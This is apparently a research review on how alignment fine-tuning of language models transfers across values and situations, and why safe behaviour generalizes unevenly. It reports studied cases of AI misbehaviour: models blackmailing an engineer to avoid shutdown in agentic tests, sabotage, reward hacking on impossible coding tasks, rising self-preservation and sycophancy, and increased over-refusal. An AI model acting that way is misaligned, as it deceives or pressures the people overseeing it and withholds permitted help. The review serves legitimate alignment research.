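A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gains 0.1 out of a possible 0.4, so the transfer is 0.25. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the original 0.6, so the transfer is −0.5. A transfer of 1 means the model now always follows the value, and −1 means it never does. Because rises and falls use different formulas, going back from 0.7 to 0.6 counts as −0.14, not −0.25. This hardly affects the results, because ranking the effects by the plain difference *a*′ − *a* gives almost the same order.

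Each combination of model and method produces a matrix with 49 rows, one for each trained value, and 66 columns, one for each tested value. Training on a value raised its score by 0.26 to 0.42 on average, depending on the model and method. The effects on other values were smaller but still considerable. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DPO, the trained value's score rose by 0.33 on average, while other values' scores moved up or down by an average of 0.18, and the largest single drop was 0.79.

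Every scenario makes two values compete, so one value can win more often only if its rivals lose more often, and no training could raise all 66 scores at once. A negative transfer therefore means that the model gives a value lower priority, though it might still follow that value well when nothing competes with it. This fits the definition of a value as a standard that shows under conflict, but we can't tell from the matrix whether training on honesty made a model better overall.

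### Predicting the side effects

If values transfer through shared features, values that a model represents similarly should affect each other most. To test this, Liu and colleagues had each model write responses that followed a value and responses that opposed it. They used the difference between the average activations for the two sets as the value's direction, often called a persona vector. They then compared the cosine similarity between each pair of directions with the transfer between the two values.

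The best activation-based measures of similarity between values had a rank correlation of 0.45 with transfer, which is how much training on one value changes another. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05, so it is almost no help in predicting transfer. Any similarity measure can reach at most about 0.89, because it gives a pair of values the same score in both directions, but transfer can differ by direction. For example, training on tact may change a model's honesty more than training on honesty changes its tact.

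This is decent evidence that transfer depends on how a model represents values when it applies them. But a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks, so it is weak for predicting transfer between any particular pair of values. Park's similarity scores also only partly predicted which map tasks would help each other. Some of the shortfall is noise. *may research note* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies, and the transfer matrices from different random splits of the data agreed at only about 0.8. Persona vectors reached 0.32 there, about half the 0.63 reached by training a second model and using its side effects as the prediction.

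Liu and colleagues used persona vectors to sort 266 values into four groups called attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. These groups matched the observed transfer between values better than two existing taxonomies based on what the values mean. Intellectual honesty belongs to integrity and support for a user's emotional growth belongs to attunement, so there is little reason to expect that training a model on one will improve the other.

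Different models seem to organise values similarly. The similarities between persona vectors had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods, which Liu and colleagues call initial evidence for a space of values that models share. We would expect this if Huh and colleagues' convergence hypothesis were true or, more simply, if the models learned from similar text. The correlation doesn't show that broad training produced the shared organisation, because all four models had broad pretraining.

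Agreement between the transfer matrices averaged 0.76. It was 0.87 to 0.94 between different models trained with the same method, but only 0.58 to 0.69 between different methods, even when the model was the same. Each method used the same data for all four models, which probably explains much of the agreement between models. A side effect found in one model is likely to appear in another with the same training, but a new method or dataset could cause different side effects.

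Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, reached a similar conclusion with 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy and power-seeking. They induced each trait separately in three models and measured how the others changed. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning again had rather different side effects, which correlated at 0.42. The table shows how accurate various predictors of fine-tuning's side effects were.

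| Predictor | Correlation with actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning the same model on other traits | 0.58 |
| Asking the model to show the trait in its system prompt | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 at best |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |

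The second row shows that many changes were much the same whichever trait the researchers trained. Hunter and colleagues call this drift. In Qwen3.5 9B, the drift was back towards the base model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the traits, so fine-tuning on almost anything apparently undoes some of the earlier post-training. This is a problem for all research on transfer between values, because training one value may seem to weaken another when almost any fine-tuning would have weakened it. It is less of a problem for Liu and colleagues, who started from base models or from models fine-tuned on data unrelated to the 66 values.

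One activation method that Liu and colleagues tested came from a team that had tried, with inconclusive results, to predict value changes from post-training data alone. That team estimated the average direction in which a dataset would push a model's activations, then measured how closely it matched the directions for about 265 values. Most predictions beat chance, but many of the values rose and fell with the model's general tendency to refuse requests, which could explain much of the success. The method also failed on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. The dataset's preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than what the model would already have written, and training on them made the model less safe.

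### Good values with harmful side effects

Warmth training is the closest example to the coding agent with two failed tests. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote model responses from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models on these responses and asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12.1 when the message also expressed an emotion.

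Three of the models also had a control version, trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the warm models' higher error rates. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer running only those tests would have missed the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues expected this result because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting each other, and models learn from text that people wrote. A feature for pleasing the user that contributes to both warmth and agreement would fit the results, but the study didn't examine the models' internals.

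Hunter and colleagues found side effects that are harder to explain. Fine-tuning for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, measured roughly in standard deviations. Training on rule-based ethics raised self-preservation by 0.57, and training on virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56. These effects went in the same direction in all three models. However, drift may explain much of the cooperation result, because fine-tuning Qwen3.5 9B on other traits also raised its compliance with harmful requests, by 0.56 on average. Each result came from a single run on 50 examples, and a demonstration of cooperation may well contain hints of other traits.

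Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, found more mixed effects across 15 values and eight models. Whichever value they induced, the models validated the user more. Positive values such as honesty and empathy made the models refuse more harmful requests, but creativity made them refuse fewer. Creativity also had a larger effect than deception or violence, which the researchers included as negative examples.

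These tests combined training on a value with a system prompt to express it. In models that had already been through post-training, the prompt accounted for most of the increase in how often the value appeared. In the chat version of Mistral, each value appeared on average in 2.8 percent of responses with neither, 4.5 percent with training alone, 43 percent with the prompt alone, and 49 percent with both. Many of the side effects in such models may therefore come from the prompt rather than the training, which makes the study weaker evidence about training than the warmth experiment is.

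### Whether coherent values are better than varied ones

Developers train many values at once, and Liu and colleagues tested whether it matters how well the values fit together. They drew 64 sets of six values and defined a set's coherence as the average cosine similarity across its 15 pairs of persona vectors. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set separately, with 2,000 preference pairs per value.

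The researchers tested whether a model would return to its values after an apparent lapse. They inserted a reply that violated one of the trained values into the conversation, as though the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. For a model trained to be considerate towards third parties, the inserted reply might help the user mistreat somebody. In cases where the model had followed its values without the inserted reply, models trained on more coherent sets of values returned to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherence calculated from written descriptions made no significant difference.

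Every set had six values and the same amount of data, so the sets differed only in which values they contained. In this design a more coherent set is a less varied one, and the result favours coherence over breadth of values. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers deliberately included as many very coherent and very incoherent sets as middling ones, which tends to produce a higher correlation than randomly chosen sets would.

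Similar values may also have an advantage unrelated to how well they fit together. If six values are nearly the same, all 12,000 examples teach much the same thing, whereas six unrelated values get 2,000 examples each. Each model was also tested only on the values it had trained on, so a model trained on six kinds of candour faced a narrower test than one trained on candour, privacy and crisis support. The experiment measured how firmly a model holds its trained values, so a model trained on a narrow set could do well and still be unprepared for situations that call for other values.

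Too much coherence could even be harmful, since a set of values chosen for their similarity may include few cases where honesty conflicts with pleasing the user. The experiment is not evidence against training across many domains, since a developer could teach a few compatible values in medicine, law and programming. It also doesn't rule out gains from reinforcement learning on many beneficial traits together, as in Jagadeesh and colleagues' full dataset.

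### Learning the value or the style

All these experiments try to train a value by giving examples of it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what models infer from examples when a value always appears with a surface feature. A model reads about a user who repeatedly chooses between two AI tools. The user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes fairness and writes informally. The model then predicts the user's choice between a harm-avoiding tool that writes informally and a fairness-promoting tool that writes formally. If it predicts the harm-avoiding tool, it has followed the value rather than the style.

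The nine models followed the value 30 percent of the time on average, and none did so more than 40 percent of the time. Random guessing would have produced 50 percent, so the models had clearly found a pattern in the examples, but in 70 percent of cases they followed the style instead of the value. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the average only to 33 percent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

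The low score doesn't clearly show a mistake, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly and a user may care more about formal writing than about the difference between avoiding harm and promoting fairness. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value is not always the reasonable prediction. When they asked people which option expressed which value, people answered with 98 percent accuracy. But they didn't ask people to infer the user's preference from the examples, so we don't know whether people would score above 50 percent either.

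The benchmark also gives models examples only in a prompt, without training them. It may show which explanation is easier for a model, and fine-tuning could change that. Still, increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made no difference, presumably because every added example paired the value with the same style.

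## Whether broader alignment training carries further

More varied training examples might help a model tell a value from a style. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for them with an analogy from computer vision. Suppose a network learns to recognise forks from pictures of forks with three to five tines. It can easily recognise a new four-tined fork, but it may well get a two-tined fork wrong, even though only the number of tines is unfamiliar. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is unfamiliar in several respects at once. The essay treats this last case as roughly analogous to that of an AI that trained as a chatbot and ends up running the world.

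Developers can broaden alignment data by adding new kinds of decision, which is like adding forks with two or six tines. The essay's examples include a user arguing that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster, and a model that has the chance to steer people towards a world it would prefer. Developers have to decide the right answer in each case, just as someone has to decide whether a two-tined object counts as a fork.

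Broader training can add new kinds of decisions, and it can also vary details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting or the length of the conversation. The equivalent of varying details in vision is changing the lighting and surface patterns. For the coding agent, adding new kinds of decisions would include more cases where honesty has a downside, while varying details would mean placing the same conflict in chats, code reviews and long sessions with tools.

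Broader training could also backfire. In the essay's thought experiment, developers train a system to reason well and seek power ruthlessly, then train it at the end to conclude that it is a helpful assistant. A strong reasoner might notice the conflict and decide that that conclusion was a mistake. Real training is less extreme, but it also mixes aims such as following instructions, keeping users engaged and solving hard problems. By the essay's own account, little work so far has directly tested what broader data does for alignment.

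### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested data that was broad in both ways. A language model wrote each conversation from a description of one of fifteen traits and one of twelve domains. For example, truthfulness in health might mean retracting a claim about a study that nobody can find, while in science it might mean separating measured results from assumed ones. The researchers steered the conversations towards competing interests, misleading framing and uncertain facts, so that simply being helpful or refusing everything would not be enough. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

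These conversations replaced 5 percent of the standard reinforcement learning data. On new conversations of the same kind, the model scored 0.607, compared with 0.406 for a baseline given the same amount of training on standard data alone. It also did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations built independently of the dataset, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. It improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, which look less like tests, but the average gain on those 16 was only 3.6 points.

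Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The model refused 23.9 percent of the time on the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2 percent for the baseline, and 2.7 percent of the time in everyday chats, up from 1.5 percent. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where neither model refused, and still found gains on 19 of 20 evaluations, averaging 11 points. Seven of the 20 test the same traits as the training data. On the other 13, the average gain was about 6 points, and the gains on tests of scheming and of deception in the model's written reasoning disappeared. Leaving out refusals may understate the improvement, since refusing is sometimes the right response. But the coding agent can't report two failed tests by refusing, so the gains measured without refusals are probably more relevant to it.

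The baseline had no beneficial-trait data, so the main result shows that this data helped, but not that its breadth did. Three further runs, each of which also replaced 5 percent of the standard data, test the effect of breadth more directly.

| Conversations added | What the reward favoured | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations |
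| All domains except health and science | Beneficial traits | Similar gains on health evaluations |
| Health only | Beneficial behaviour | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations |
| All twelve domains | Generic helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 evaluations |

In the run without health and science data, the model still improved on evaluations that used grading criteria written by physicians, so the full dataset's gains in health didn't depend on its health examples. But the model was already familiar with medicine, because OpenAI uses health data at several stages of training. The run therefore tested only whether beneficial behaviour would carry over to a familiar subject.

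The health-only run tested transfer in the opposite direction. Besides the large gain on impossible coding tasks, the model's score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 59.5 to 66.3 percent, and its score on questions about its own goals and preferences rose from 94.0 to 98.3 percent. Its score on a broader test of misalignment rose from 84.0 to 87.7 percent, but this increase was not statistically significant.

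Jagadeesh and colleagues don't directly compare the model trained only on health data with the one trained on all twelve domains. The health-only model had a larger average gain, 11.3 points compared with 9.1, but the averages cover different sets of evaluations, so they don't show that narrow data works better. The impossible coding tasks allow a rough comparison. With health data alone, the score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 13.6 to 40.0 percent. With all twelve domains, it rose from 14.5 to 36.4 percent among tasks that neither model refused, which was nearly all of them. The broader training therefore seems to have added nothing on this evaluation. One evaluation isn't enough to decide whether broader training helps, especially since the twelve-domain model barely improved when the team used impossible coding tasks to test whether a monitor could detect cheating. In that test,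 it misbehaved 47.3 percent of the time, compared with 49.7 percent for the baseline.

The two datasets may also have differed in more than their number of domains, because the health-only conversations resembled OpenAI's usual health training data. Health may be an unusually good single domain to train on. Medical conversations often involve uncertainty, serious risks and a user who hopes for a particular answer, so they create many conflicts that reveal a model's values. A developer who chose music or mathematics might see much less transfer.

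The run with the generic reward isolates the effect of the reward better than the other runs isolate their factors, because it used the same twelve-domain conversations and changed only what the reward favoured. The generic reward produced no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, while the beneficial-trait reward produced significant gains on seven. Varied situations therefore did very little without a reward for the right behaviour, as the earlier example of graders who weigh honesty and pleasing the user equally suggests.

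Jagadeesh and colleagues also asked whether alignment evaluations measure something in common. If good behaviour depended mostly on one shared feature, models that did well on one evaluation should tend to do well on the rest. Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations, the average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107. This is very weak, though above chance, as shuffled scores gave averages between about −0.02 and 0.03. It fell to 0.063 after adjusting for the models' general capability. Even two tests of reward hacking did not correlate strongly.

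Yet training on beneficial traits improved 44 of 53 evaluations at once, more than such weak correlations would suggest. One possible reason is that the experiment changed just 5 percent of the data, while released models differ in many ways that each affect only a few evaluations, which hides whatever the evaluations have in common. Neither result shows that the evaluations depend on a shared feature, because the researchers measured behaviour, not activations.

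### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the twelve-domain model's good behaviour would persist when they prompted it to act against its training. In one test, they prompted the models to play a medical adviser who gives inaccurate and misleading guidance. Across five health and mental health evaluations, the baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompting for careful medical advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trained model had not simply stopped responding to prompts.

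This comparison is fair in that both models had the same amount of reinforcement learning. But health was one of the twelve training domains, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would resist a harmful prompt in a domain it wasn't trained on.

In the other test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Scores on two health evaluations fell by an average of 0.33 in the comparison model and 0.26 in the beneficial-trait model. On three broader alignment evaluations, which can reveal emergent misalignment, scores fell by an average of 0.36 in the comparison model but only 0.10 in the beneficial-trait model, so the effects of the harmful training spread much less in the latter.

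Here, however, the comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning. A large amount of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change whether or not it rewards beneficial traits, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't separate this effect from the effect of rewarding those traits. They also don't report either test for the health-only model, so we don't know whether training across more domains makes good behaviour last longer.

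### Near-copies, reasons and advice

Anthropic's work in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) began with Claude 4 models sometimes resorting to blackmail in fictional tests of "agentic misalignment". In these tests, a model acting as an agent can do something unethical to protect itself or its goal. For example, it reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers think the main cause of the blackmail was that safety training at the time consisted mostly of chats without tools.

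Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the harmful action in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with responses that avoid the harmful action | 30 million | 15% |
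| Near-copies with responses that also reason about ethics and values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The drop from 15 to 3 percent isolates the effect of response quality fairly well, because both datasets used the same kind of scenario and the model avoided the harmful action in both. To get the better responses, the researchers generated them with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, then removed those instructions before training. The model therefore learned from responses that explained why the harmful action would be wrong, instead of ones that often just ignored the opportunity to take it.

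The advice dataset looks like stronger evidence for breadth, but it suggests that variety helped only in combination with quality. It matched a dataset of near-copies 28 times its size, even though its conversations involve no tools and the user, not the model, faces the dilemma. It was also made more carefully. Claude reviewed and improved each prompt, and finally rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the prompt improvements, the rate of harmful actions rose to only 2 percent. Without the final rewriting, it rose to 19 percent, close to the rate with no extra training, so the same sort of dilemmas with weaker responses did almost nothing.

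The model trained on the advice data did have an advantage outside these tests. It did better overall than models trained on either set of near-copies in an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in distant situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. The two models differ in other ways too, but training on near-copies of a test clearly makes that test a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

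In a partial replication, Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that similar advice data improved Gemini 3 Flash on four quite different tests. One measures whether the model, acting as a therapist, confirms a client's delusions. In another, an auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over five turns.

The team also found that training examples with too little variety can teach the wrong behavior. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, they wrote many examples in which it did so. Each example was reasonable, but after training the model asked for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The data included no clear requests with direct answers, so always asking for clarification fit every example. To teach honesty, a developer would similarly need to include cases where the honest report is good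 news, or the model may learn to sound doubtful about everything.

### Documents, stories and unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing what a model expects of AIs in general. They trained it on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving well, written like pretraining text instead of chats. Training on a large set that emphasised stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. In other experiments, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced harmful behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

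The effect of adding the stories could come from more varied formats, but the stories also added training text and showed the characters' reasons from their own point of view. The researchers are unsure which parts of the stories matter. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

The experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* that comes closest to isolating the effect of breadth added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request. The user's message was unchanged, and the model never needed the tools. Mixing these tasks with the original ones made scores on the agentic tests improve faster. The paper's introduction calls the reduction in misbehaviour substantial, but its results section describes the improvement as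 small, though significant.

This is evidence that training on more varied formats helps, which makes sense given how much tool definitions alone can weaken refusals. It doesn't test breadth of domains or values, because the requests were the same. It also doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, because some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable, which made the tasks harder as well as more varied.

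### Identical examples, different values

Varied examples help separate a value from the other patterns that fit the training data. Another approach is to tell the model in advance which value the examples express. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on many synthetic documents about its "model spec", a written description of how its developer wants it to behave.

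In the simplest experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were fine-tuned on the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. Before the fine-tuning, one copy was trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by support for America. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second supported more pro-American positions in politics. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than combining them with the cheese training.

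The design isolates the effect of the documents well, because both models were trained on the same examples of behaviour. Similarly, documents explaining that the training was meant to teach honesty might lead the medical model to carry over its honesty instead of its cautious tone.

The method also reduced agentic misalignment, although the fine-tuning consisted only of single-turn chats. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning on chats with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent. With the documents, the models needed between 10 and 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach a similar result, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. In Qwen3, fine-tuning with written reasoning but no documents eventually matched the method when given much more fine-tuning data.

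Li and colleagues then compared covering more cases with giving more reasons. They expanded a five-rule spec in two ways, adding many subrules in one version and explanations of the values behind the rules in the other. The two expanded specs were the same length, and all versions used the same amount of training data. Both expansions reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to prevent one failure, in which the model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with subrules. Broader coverage therefore helped even with the amount of training data fixed, but the breadth was in the written rules, not in the domains of the conversations.

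### When the examples contradict the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that a few examples can outweigh a great many documents. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both methods gave the same answer. When the methods later gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When they changed 164 of the examples (2 percent) to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, that figure fell to 13 percent. In conversation, both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally.

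The effect was also large in the other direction. A model that had read about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time, but only 46 percent of the time when 2 percent of the examples favoured the charter. The few examples in which the two motives conflict seem to matter far more than the thousands in which they agree. This is a problem for a developer whose data rewards some half-truths, but it also suggests that a few well-chosen examples of conflict could correct a large dataset that leaves the value ambiguous.

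Describing a rule in documents also taught it much less reliably than demonstrating it, which supports using broader demonstrations. In another experiment, fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Midtraining on the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. Models learned the five demonstrated clauses fully with or without this midtraining. In a separate setting with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the rules even made models follow the undemonstrated rules less.

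Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a model that gave no written reasoning, midtraining on the charter increased charter-following choices by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning. The setting is artificial and most results come from a single training run, but a developer could easily encounter similar conditions.

Other midtraining studies also found limits. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a model trained on 340 million tokens about AIs choosing the aligned action in difficult scenarios. After later training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, it did better on multiple-choice questions close to those scenarios. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it did about as well overall as a model trained on text about AIs choosing the misaligned action. The documents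 described actions in fictional scenarios instead of explaining the model's own spec, which may be why they had less effect than Anthropic's. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that a clear advantage from 3,000 documents about compassion for animals disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

### The missing comparison

A test of breadth would vary the number of domains while keeping the quality of the data fixed. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) instead kept the domains fixed and varied the data and training method. They had Qwen 3.6 27B write its own alignment tasks from a model spec, check them, and judge its own responses. For comparison, they trained the same model by existing methods on a similar number of prompts from the same twelve domains (14,976, compared with 14,274 for *SIGMA*).

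The rate of agentic misalignment fell from 79.1 percent to 3.8 percent after fine-tuning on the SIGMA tasks, and to 11.6 percent after the better of the two comparison methods. With reinforcement learning, the rates were 9.0 and 25.1 percent, respectively. Both datasets consisted of single-turn prompts, so variety across twelve domains was enough to produce considerable transfer to agents with tools. Better tasks and responses increased that transfer substantially.

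SIGMA's tasks come in pairs that differ in one important fact, such as whether the agent has permission to act. This variety is useful because a model that learns only the surface pattern will get one task in each pair wrong. The tasks also differed from the comparison prompts in several other ways, so the pairing may not explain the gain.

The reward mattered here too. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded only general compliance with the spec, the model's score for carrying out harmful requests with tools rose from 22.6 to 26.7. When they added specific grading criteria for each task, the score fell to 14.9.

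*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fixed-budget comparison of broad and narrow data. The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained only to be helpful, and fine-tuned each version on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many categories in the broad versions, including weapons, cybercrime and misinformation, but only one category in the narrow versions, either harassment or illegal acts. They repeated this with four constitutions, three based on ethical theories and one that made the model subordinate to humans.

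All the narrow models became safer than the original model on a general benchmark and improved on categories that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Narrow data therefore produced some transfer, as it did in the health-only run. The ranking of the four constitutions changed between broad and narrow training, so a developer who compares constitutions on familiar kinds of request may not pick the one that transfers best.

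The experiment uses a small, older model and mostly measures whether it complies with harmful requests. Its categories are kinds of harm, not domains such as medicine and programming, and a general tendency to refuse could explain much of the transfer. Honesty about failed tests is harder to learn as a general tendency, because no single type of response is right in every case.

Broad safety data is also not always enough. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) found that fine-tuning four models on well-behaved research data made them behave worse in situations involving privacy. Adding general safety examples did not reliably fix this, even when they outnumbered the research examples four to one.

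*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment with harmful data that varies the number of domains while holding the amount of training constant. None of the experiments described here does the same for honesty or beneficial traits. To do so, researchers could leave engineering and coding out of the training data, then train some models on 11,000 conversations from a single domain and others on 1,000 from each of eleven domains. They would keep the traits, the rewards, the number of training steps and the process for writing the conversations the same. They would also need to repeat the single-domain training with several domains, in case health is unusual.

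Jagadeesh and colleagues could get preliminary evidence from their existing runs with little extra work. The twelve-domain and health-only runs replaced the same share of the data, so the researchers could at least report both on the same evaluations, although the runs would still differ in the type of conversation.

A second experiment would need to vary the number of traits, because the health-only run narrowed the domain but not the traits. A model trained only on honesty in medicine might transfer less than one also trained on fairness, caution and openness to correction in medicine. Both experiments should report the worst results as well as the averages. Training on eleven domains might produce the same average honesty as training on one and still prevent the few serious failures that matter most to someone relying on a coding agent's report.

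## Why safe behaviour can fail to transfer even from varied training

Varied alignment training has produced uneven gains on unfamiliar tests, and it isn't clear that more variety would even them out. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that better training may not remove the whole problem, because how to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than how to do it at all.

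The coding agent roughly illustrates this. An agent that ignores honesty can end every job by reporting that everything works. An honest agent has to change its report when two tests fail, even if the rest of the job is identical. After watching both agents on a few jobs, an observer would find the dishonest agent's next report much easier to predict.

### How fast the right action changes

Slutzky and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input:

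Lip(*f*) = largest value of ‖*f*(V₁) − *f*(V₂)‖ / ‖V₁ − V₂‖

where V₁ and V₂ range over all pairs of different inputs. Here the input is a task and the output is the best way of acting in it. If the constant is 2, moving to a task 0.1 away changes the best way of acting by at most 0.2.

A learner that faces a new task can copy its answer from the most similar training task. Its error is at most the Lipschitz constant times the distance between the two tasks. If the constant doubles, the training tasks have to be twice as close together to guarantee the same error, which takes 2³ = 8 times as many tasks when they differ along three dimensions. More elaborate learners have similar guarantees. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes limits on the gap between training and test error that grow with the Lipschitz constant of the functions a model could learn.

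These are upper limits, so a high constant makes poor generalization possible but not certain. The argument suggests that a developer needs more variety to teach safety than to teach skill, not that variety is useless.

### The control problem and the bound

The proof concerns linear control, a standard problem in engineering. Suppose a controller has to keep several rooms near their target temperatures. The state *x* lists how far each room is from its target, the action *u* is the heating or cooling, and *w* is a disturbance such as a draught:

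*x*ₜ₊₁ = A*x*ₜ + B*u*ₜ + D*w*ₜ

A describes how deviations persist and spread between rooms, B how the actions affect the rooms, and D how the disturbances do. At each step the controller pays

cost = *x*ₜᵀQ*x*ₜ + *u*ₜᵀR*u*ₜ

where Q sets how much each deviation matters and R how much each action costs. Only Q changes from one task to the next.

The best action is a matrix K multiplied by the current state, and K depends on Q. The unsafe controller, K_unsafe(Q), minimises the expected cost when the disturbances are random and average zero. The safe controller, K_safe(Q), minimises the cost under the worst sequence of disturbances of a limited total size. Generalizing across tasks means learning the map from Q to K well enough to use it on new values of Q. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

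Lip(K_safe) / Lip(K_unsafe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

The symbols on the right have the following meanings:

- ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a state. It is below 1, so deviations die out without any action, and they die out faster when it is small.
- ‖B‖ is the strongest effect that an action of size 1 can have on the state.
- ‖R⁻¹‖ is 1 divided by the cost of the cheapest action of size 1.
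- α is the alignment factor, which is at most 1. It equals 1 if deviations along a single direction are the slowest to die out, the easiest to influence and the cheapest to act on.

If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the bound is 1/(6‖A‖). For ‖A‖ = 0.1 it is about 1.67, so the safe controller's Lipschitz constant is at least 1.67 times the unsafe one's. For ‖A‖ = 0.2 it is about 0.83, so the bound no longer shows that safety is harder, though it doesn't show that safety is easier either.

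In this example the bound falls to 1 at ‖A‖ ≈ 0.17. The proof also requires deviations to die out fairly quickly, which here means ‖A‖ must be below about 0.26. The theorem therefore shows that safety is harder when ‖A‖ is below about 0.17, is uninformative between 0.17 and 0.26, and doesn't apply above 0.26. The theorem also requires A, B, D and R to be symmetric and to commute, which lets the proof split the problem into separate one-dimensional ones.

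The ratio can be very large when ‖A‖ is small. Deviations then disappear almost at once, so the unsafe controller's best action is close to zero in every task. The safe controller still has to guard against a draught that keeps blowing in the worst direction, and how strongly it should respond depends on Q.

### An exact case with one room

With only one room, one can solve both problems exactly. Write *a* for the share of a deviation that remains after one step and *q* for the weight on deviations, between 0 and 1, and let the other constants equal 1. The safe controller's response per degree of deviation is

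safe response = the smaller of *q*/(1 − *a*) and *a*

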